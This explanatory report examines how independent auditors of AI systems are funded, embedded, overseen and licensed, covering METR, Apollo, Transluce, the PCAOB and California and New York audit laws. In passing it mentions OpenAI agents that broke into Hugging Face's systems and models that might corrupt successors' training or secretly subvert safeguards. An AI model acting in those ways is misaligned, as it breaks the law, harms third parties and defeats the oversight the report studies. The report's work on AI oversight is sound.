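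Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That leaves open when he and OpenAI began discussing the position, and a prospective position can create the same conflict of interest as a current one.

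Auditors' funding is also disputed. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, which makes it stricter than Transluce. It does accept large amounts of free tokens (the units in which companies bill for use of their models) for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges considers these a payment in kind worth millions of dollars. METR would need some tokens to test the models under any arrangement, just as a food inspector needs samples, but those it uses for other research are harder to distinguish from a gift.

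Gyges also traces a longer chain of funding. METR grew out of a research centre funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has since received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the donors always intended the money for METR but admits having no proof. This is the weakest part of the case, because a donor has little control over a particular report when the money has passed through several organisations.

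Similar links exist across the field. In the first part of the series, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman points out that a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and that many evaluators developed with funding from effective altruism. This movement seeks to do the most good possible, and many of its members consider advanced AI a grave danger. Curi reports that some evaluators, including people at METR, have drawn criticism for close ties to the movement. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the top AI companies.

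The two complaints imply opposite biases. Friendship with Anthropic's staff might lead an evaluator to go easy on the company, while a prior belief that AI could be catastrophic might lead it to exaggerate the danger. METR states openly that humanity could lose control of AI systems. There is no reason to think the two biases would cancel out, and they may affect different parts of a report. An evaluator might overstate the risks from the industry and understate the failings of the developer it knows best.

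METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May, it criticised the analysis behind Anthropic's assessment of automated AI research, partly for not considering that AI might substantially speed up research at an earlier stage than Anthropic's argument assumed. In November, it published evidence that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to do either. But readers can't tell from published criticism whether an evaluator left out other criticism to be friendly to the company, and METR did leave some unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report.

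METR's older defence was that it had never claimed to be a full auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with companies as informal pilots and says METR did not yet have the formal arrangements it wanted. That defence is less convincing now that Anthropic presents METR's access to the company's offices and systems as a way for outsiders to check its promises. Gyges suggests that METR let an accounting firm review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, which would be a sensible next step.

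### Would strict rules exclude the experts?

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit. They also said, correctly, that people from frontier developers have the right skills to evaluate models. If a rule in force in December 2026 required auditors to wait four years after working for a developer, it would exclude anyone who had held such a job since the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. METR has only about 35 employees, so losing even a few specialists would hurt it.

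Hiring from outside the field can also create conflicts of interest. A large consultancy has many staff who have never worked for an AI developer, but it mainly sells advice, which was the problem at Enron. University researchers may depend on the same companies for grants or computing power. Nobody appears to have counted how many qualified people would remain under each rule, so both sides are guessing.

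The number matters less if the rules differ by role. *PNAS* requires authors to disclose recent interests but doesn't ban them from publishing, and the cardiologists let conflicted experts speak but not vote. An AI audit could work the same way. The lead auditor and anyone else who decides the opinion would hold no shares in the company or its rivals, and would have no close family working at the company, no job talks under way with it and no recent employment there. A former employee could still explain how the company trains its models or help design a test, and the report would list the connection.

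A second auditor with different funders and friends could then review the evidence behind the most important conclusions. This would be a modest version of the Gujarat back-checks and would also show whether a well-connected evaluator reaches different conclusions from an unconnected one. Many statisticians and lawyers are qualified to audit the hiring tool and have no link to its vendor, so regulators could apply the strict rules to that whole audit team now.

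## Can an auditor working inside the company stay independent?

Some outsiders who assess frontier developers now work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. They can see far more than a visitor could, but they depend on the company's permission to be there.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He cited banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their findings.

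The case for embedding is still strong. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by trying to corrupt the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm, which a test of the finished model can't show. Apollo tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers and hopes to do this kind of embedded work, so it would benefit if companies accepted the argument. The hiring tool rarely needs an embedded evaluator, since its auditor can learn most of what matters from the software and the applicants' records.

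### Six days at OpenAI

The August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face's systems, involved a very limited form of inside access. METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI released its own technical report the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

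Three people worked for six days, which is at most 18 person-days. They had to keep to the seven agreed questions and could not query the main model. Goyal and colleagues add that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

OpenAI's right to redact the report seems to have mattered less than the other limits, which did more to restrict what the investigators could learn. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

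The Decoder reports that METR has since described what a thorough investigation would need. Investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. Ideally, someone would also remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changed. The August investigation fell well short of this standard. But METR also sees a use for narrower early investigations, which can give the public basic facts sooner, and the August investigation can fairly be described as one of these.

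### The Forum's five conditions

Details of the incident alarmed people in the field, and the heads of several AI companies soon called for embedded evaluators. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on the terms. More than 100 people signed it, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

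1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. Frontier developers don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.
2. Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact material only within a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
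4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and their funding does not depend on avoiding such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The company may withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

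Several signatories would benefit from these terms because they work for organisations that want to be embedded, including Transluce and METR. That doesn't make the terms unreasonable, and most of them resemble the rules for financial auditors. The third condition is the weakest, because a company could describe much of the evidence about a model as critical intellectual property, and the letter doesn't specify who would judge that claim.

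### The dispute over publication

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

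The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have employees observe the evaluators at work. Another was to stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

The fear is reasonable, since an embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its very expensive models. But both remedies would weaken the evaluation. An engineer is less likely to admit that a safety test was rushed if a colleague from another department is taking notes. The ban on working at two companies would be tolerable if it applied only to individuals, although an organisation as small as METR would soon run short of staff. If it applied to whole organisations, no evaluator could compare two developers from the inside.

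A third person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. For example, a competitor would want to know how much computing power a training run used, but an evaluator may need the same figure to judge how fast the company's models are improving. The Forum addresses this by allowing redactions but limiting their grounds and duration. Both sides therefore accept that companies will remove some material, but they disagree about how much and who should make the final decision.

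### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR two days after the Reuters story. It said evaluators would see safety information that the company can't make public and would publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

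Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, so METR can still publish its view of the danger when some findings are redacted.

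OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's assessors. Apollo published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz quotes further details from both sides in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

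| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Staff | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
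| What the company provides | Equipment, workspace and free tokens, but no fee | Tools and computing power | Computing power, equipment and workspace, but no fee |
| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

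Apollo's work comes closest to an audit, because it will test four stated claims: that training did not encourage OpenAI's models to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests don't provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of OpenAI's methods for preventing such behaviour, so it already has a relationship to protect.

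Apollo also accepted an unusual restriction on interviews. If an engineer says, for example, that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against careless remarks, but it gives OpenAI a say over evidence from its own staff. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

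Transluce has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If it found deception in one, it couldn't tell the public. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

METR's first task at OpenAI is limited to looking for undesirable behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine samples of the model at different stages, its transcripts and the monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of the company's monitors.

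Goodfire's role looks least like an audit. It will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz likens this to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI could still influence its judgement as a possible future buyer. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but outsiders have little reason to treat it as a check on OpenAI.

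### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers say the November terms fall far short of this.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. This is a loss because messages written at the time can reveal doubts that people later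 forget or prefer not to mention in an interview.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics have the stronger argument. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's claim to be meeting its commitments under the White House accord is plausible, but notes that its announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily. Its strengths include the involvement of several organisations with different skills and Transluce's route to the board. Transluce and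 OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. If the terms of that assessment are just as narrow, it will be hard to keep calling the programme a first step.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how far AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, is the best test so far of what an embedded evaluator can tell the public. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 140 days of work, nearly eight times the most that the three investigators could have spent at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly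 to analyse data.

The estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before relied on Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark results. METR calculated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

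METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Readers can see these estimates but not most of the evidence METR found most informative in assessing risk. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This justification has some merit, because an account of how AI speeds up research might help competitors speed up too and so add to the danger METR was assessing. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

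At the top of the report, METR discloses the redactions and says it could still freely share its main conclusions about risk. A later table lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR says that this table and notes in the text together cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but warns that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing the information they protect.

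Readers can see from these disclosures where the gaps are, but not how someone else would interpret the missing evidence. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Another competent evaluator might therefore have reached a different conclusion, which makes relying on METR's interpretation riskier than it would be if the evidence were clear-cut.

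Inside access let METR publish something an outsider could not have known. According to Brinsa, METR's companion review of Anthropic's August risk report used the private version to suggest that calling the speed-up "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from that review, so it is encouraging that this criticism appeared.

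An evaluator can also examine how a company redacts its own reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR worked from an unredacted copy and summarized for readers what Anthropic had removed from the public version. This check is useful because a company's own report may not explain what is missing.

### When can a reader trust a redacted report?

The most important condition is the evaluator's right to say whether redactions affected its conclusions. This right let METR tell readers in August that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted, and in November that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. Without it, readers could not have known that one report showed them far more of its evidence than the other. The right must also cover refused requests, as it does for Transluce, because a company can otherwise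 avoid disclosing a redaction by withholding the whole document.

Even when an evaluator is frank about redactions, readers still have to take its word. Someone else should therefore see the full report and be able to object publicly if the redacted version misleads. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can at least see Transluce's full findings, and it is better placed to do so than the executives who run the company. But it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so a second evaluator or a regulator would be more convincing. Such a check matters most for reports like METR's November assessment, where the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations.

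The permitted grounds for redaction matter somewhat less. Apollo's agreement rightly rules out removing a finding just because it is unfavourable, but a company can usually find a confidential detail in an unfavourable finding. Such a ban therefore needs a neutral person who can read the passage and decide whether the stated reason is genuine.

An evaluator who hopes to keep working inside the company has a reason to leave out unwelcome findings, and a redaction statement cannot show what the evaluator chose to omit. A contract could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing employee-like access for a fixed period and requiring the company to explain publicly if it ends that access early. The company would then find it harder to use access as a reward for good behaviour.

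## Who checks the auditors?

Secure access protects an auditor who wants to report bad news, but it doesn't prevent careless auditing, which few readers could detect. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom, the group behind one of California's new audit laws, quotes Shea Brown, head of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, who feels bad for clients because they can't tell from outside whether a firm can do the work. Its staff may have impressive CVs but have never audited anything.

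If buyers can't recognise careful work, they won't pay extra for it. One audit firm might ask a hiring-software vendor for every applicant's record, while a cheaper rival accepts a sample that the vendor picked. Both firms report that the vendor passed, so the careful firm loses business.

A company can also get a clean report by shopping around among honest auditors. Suppose each competent auditor has a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a company whose system has such a flaw quietly tries up to five auditors and publishes the first clean report, it has about a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting one. A supervisor could prevent this by making auditors register every engagement, including those the client ends early.

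### How accounting does it

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. Firms must register with the board to do this work, and the board can fine them or revoke their registration.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) describes how the PCAOB inspects audit firms. The board inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it with the board. The firm can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the final version.

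The board must publish a report on each inspection, but it initially withholds criticism of the firm's quality control. If the firm does not fix those problems within 12 months, the board publishes the criticism, as it did with one firm in March (PCAOB, 2026).

Inspectors find many weak audits. Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025) reports that the PCAOB inspected 171 firms in 2024. Across all inspected firms, the share of audits with too little evidence rose from 29 per cent in 2020 to 40 per cent in 2022. The PCAOB reported 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with faults in 66 per cent of the audits inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

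A deficient audit is one in which the auditor did not do enough to know whether the accounts were right, so these figures don't mean that 39 per cent of company accounts were wrong. In its report on Deloitte, which had three deficient audits out of 64, the PCAOB (2026) notes that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts contain a material error. Similarly, an AI audit that passed a chatbot on too little evidence would be deficient even if the chatbot was safe.

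### Better audits or softer inspections?

The rate for the four largest firms fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34 and 33 per cent in 2025, according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026). The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) treats the falling rates as meaningful progress, though the center represents audit firms.

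The article on CLS Blue Sky Blog questions the fall from 20 to 8 per cent. It puts the odds that the fall happened by chance at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. Since the change of administration in 2025, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut the PCAOB's budget and required it to shed staff. The dates of the four reports were also spread over nine weeks, when a year earlier all four had the same date. One possible reason is that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. The article describes this as speculation, and the law keeps the drafts secret.

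The evidence of a change in discipline is clearer. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports that in 2025 the board completed 28 cases over audit work before its chair left in July and five afterwards, a drop from about four a month to one. More than 98 per cent of the year's $17.6 million in penalties came before the departure. The board may have hurried some of the earlier cases through, but its legal powers were the same in both periods.

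Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement in inspection results is real. An overseer of AI auditors could avoid this doubt by publishing which findings it dropped between the draft and the final report, and why.

### What already exists for AI

Nothing in AI yet does all of the PCAOB's work, but several schemes each do part of it.

| Scheme | Who follows it | Main requirements | Who checks |
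|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Evaluators who choose to | No control by the company under evaluation; disclosure of conflicts | The evaluator fills in a checklist |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify how companies manage AI | Impartiality, AI expertise and enough time for each audit | National accreditation bodies |
| EU notified bodies | Organisations that assess certain high-risk systems under the AI Act | Expertise, liability insurance, and independence from the provider and its competitors | National authorities, which can suspend or withdraw the designation |
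| Professional credentials | Individuals who choose to | Usually an exam on AI and auditing | The professional body that awards them |

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so evaluators wrote their own rules. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard, at about 19 pages, does not draw on the large existing literature on conflicts of interest. It forbids financial control by the company under evaluation but, unlike the EU's rules for notified bodies, does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. It also can't deal with an evaluator who softens a report in the hope of being invited back. The larger weakness is that evaluators complete the checklist themselves. METR could truthfully answer "No" on simultaneous employment even though one evaluator had been in job talks with Anthropic. METR disclosed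 the talks separately, but a less candid evaluator could have left them out.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. A national accreditor decides whether each body meets them. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, told Fathom that an industry paid by its clients will always look partial, so accreditors have to make sure that everyone follows the right rules. But these certificates cover how a company manages AI, so the chatbot company could earn one by having a sound process for assessing risks, even if its model was dangerous.

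EU notified bodies examine systems more directly, but they will review few of them. The AI Act requires their review mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The vendor of the hiring tool can assess its own product, and the scheme doesn't cover general-purpose models.

ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers a credential in AI auditing to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. Fathom thinks the existing credentials often prove very little. An accreditor could learn more by testing whether applicants can find planted flaws.

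Governments have started to describe what makes a good evaluator. NAAIMES (2026), a document from an international network of government AI institutes, sets out best practice for third-party evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence, but neither document licenses evaluators.

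### California's licensed verifiers

California has gone furthest towards licensing private AI auditors. An early version of its bill SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI systems. According to LegiPlex's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*, courts hearing lawsuits over harm would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. This would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification and an equally strong one to look for a lenient certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, and the early bill ran that risk.

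The final bill omits the legal protection. It also omits a state standards commission that was still in the January 2026 version. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of that version. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

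*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to set, by 1 January 2028, the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and the procedures for suspending them. Possible grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and misleading audit reports. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. In court, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

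A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, registered auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it or retaliate against whistleblowers on their own staff. The first rule would have barred the job talks during METR's assessment if the law had covered that work. CalMatters also reports that the state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an estimate that an earlier version would cost $5–10 million a year to run. Industry associations opposed the bill in 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*.

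Newsom signed this bill too, Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to define an adequate audit. For now, California can remove a bad auditor from its list but can't require frontier developers to hire a good one.

### Three designs for an overseer

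The cheapest design is a private standards body that the industry helps run. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing one. Engineers at these companies know which tests are feasible, and a private body could change its rules within weeks. Private certification has also worked for household goods. Fathom's example is the UL mark on a toaster, which buyers trust without thinking about it.

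But these three companies would be helping to write the criteria for their own audits, and they could make the audits less effective just by narrowing what the rules cover. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry association, describes how member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which lets a company decide that one isn't. Politicians have less influence over a private body than over a government agency, but that helps little if the companies control the body from the start.

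Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would come in tiers with endorsements for particular specialties, so the body could stop a firm from auditing biological risks but let it continue auditing cybersecurity. They also want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for published studies of how good audits are.

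The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal variant, a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and pay them from fees that companies opt into. Companies that joined could no longer shop for a lenient auditor. The proposal leaves the audits to private firms, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. Those decisions would also expose the clearinghouse to political pressure, though it would have no test results of its own to suppress.

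The PCAOB's recent history is the best evidence on this middle design, and it is discouraging. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through fees, so it does not depend on taxpayers, but the SEC could still cut its budget and replace its members. The largest audit firms may have benefited most. Capture by politicians and capture by industry can therefore overlap, because a government that favours an industry can weaken the overseer to help it.

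Under the third design, government experts do the auditing. They have no clients to lose, and they can handle weapons secrets that private firms can't. Their weakness is that they answer to politicians. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, covers the US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. In April a new director was hired and fired within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its research.

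Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had similarly reported in October that three senior officials were to move to the White House and that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help run the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that someone might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the tech industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders can't check while the centre publishes nothing.

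On this record, direct government auditing is the easiest design for politicians to capture, and an industry-run body is the easiest for companies to capture. The non-profit is the best of the three if it has stronger legal protection than the PCAOB. Several authorities should appoint its board for fixed terms, its budget should be set years ahead, and it should have to publish each inspection by a deadline. Government testers would still be useful for the most secret work.

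### How many qualified auditors are there?

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI auditors there are. Fathom says a large company looking for an AI evaluator calls one of a "handful of recognized names". The AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve members, and METR has only about 35 employees. More than 200 people have now signed the Forum's letter on embedded evaluators, but many are researchers who don't do audits.

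A rough calculation suggests that auditing frontier developers would not take a huge workforce. METR spent about 140 person-days on one question at Anthropic. If each of the four risk categories took as long at each of the six companies in the White House accord, a yearly round would take 3,360 person-days, or about 15 people working full time. Quarterly rounds would take about 60 people. Deeper audits would take more, and auditing ordinary systems such as hiring tools would take many more, though they would need less specialized skills.

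The harder problem is that few people have the right mix of skills. Fathom describes two separate communities, one that knows how to gather evidence and stand behind a written opinion, and another that knows how AI systems fail. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract to cover the skills they lack. Firms also stay out of auditing because it is unclear who is liable when a system passes an audit and later causes harm. Brown wants specialised insurance for auditors.

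The shortage of auditors also weakens supervision. If an overseer suspended one of the few organisations able to audit a frontier developer, there might be nobody left to do the work, and the organisation would know it. Until there are more auditors, an overseer can more credibly threaten fines, bans on individuals or the loss of a single specialty than the closure of a whole firm.

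## What have legally required audits achieved?

Better auditors and stricter supervision are worth paying for only if audits change what companies do. Two laws have required independent audits for long enough to provide some evidence. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms.

### What New York City's law requires

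New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor may not have a financial stake in the employer or the result. The employer is responsible for meeting these requirements, although most employers lease their tools from a vendor.

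The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

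impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 30 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the most-selected group, the first group's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

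| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 180 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

The ratio is 0.84 both for all women compared with all men and for all Black applicants compared with all white applicants. How badly Black women do is visible only when applicants are grouped by both sex and race.

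Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 usually draws closer scrutiny. An employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and may still lose in court with a higher one. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance says that an employer need not stop using a tool whose audit shows a disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it.

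The required calculations also leave out age and disability. In 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. The ratios required in New York would not have revealed that bias. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, so 19 Native American applicants in a pool of 1,000 could be left out of the report. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

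### The search for posted audits

The law's drafters relied mainly on publicity. They expected applicants to see the audit results and avoid unfair employers, which would lead employers to want fairer tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether applicants could find the results. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both.

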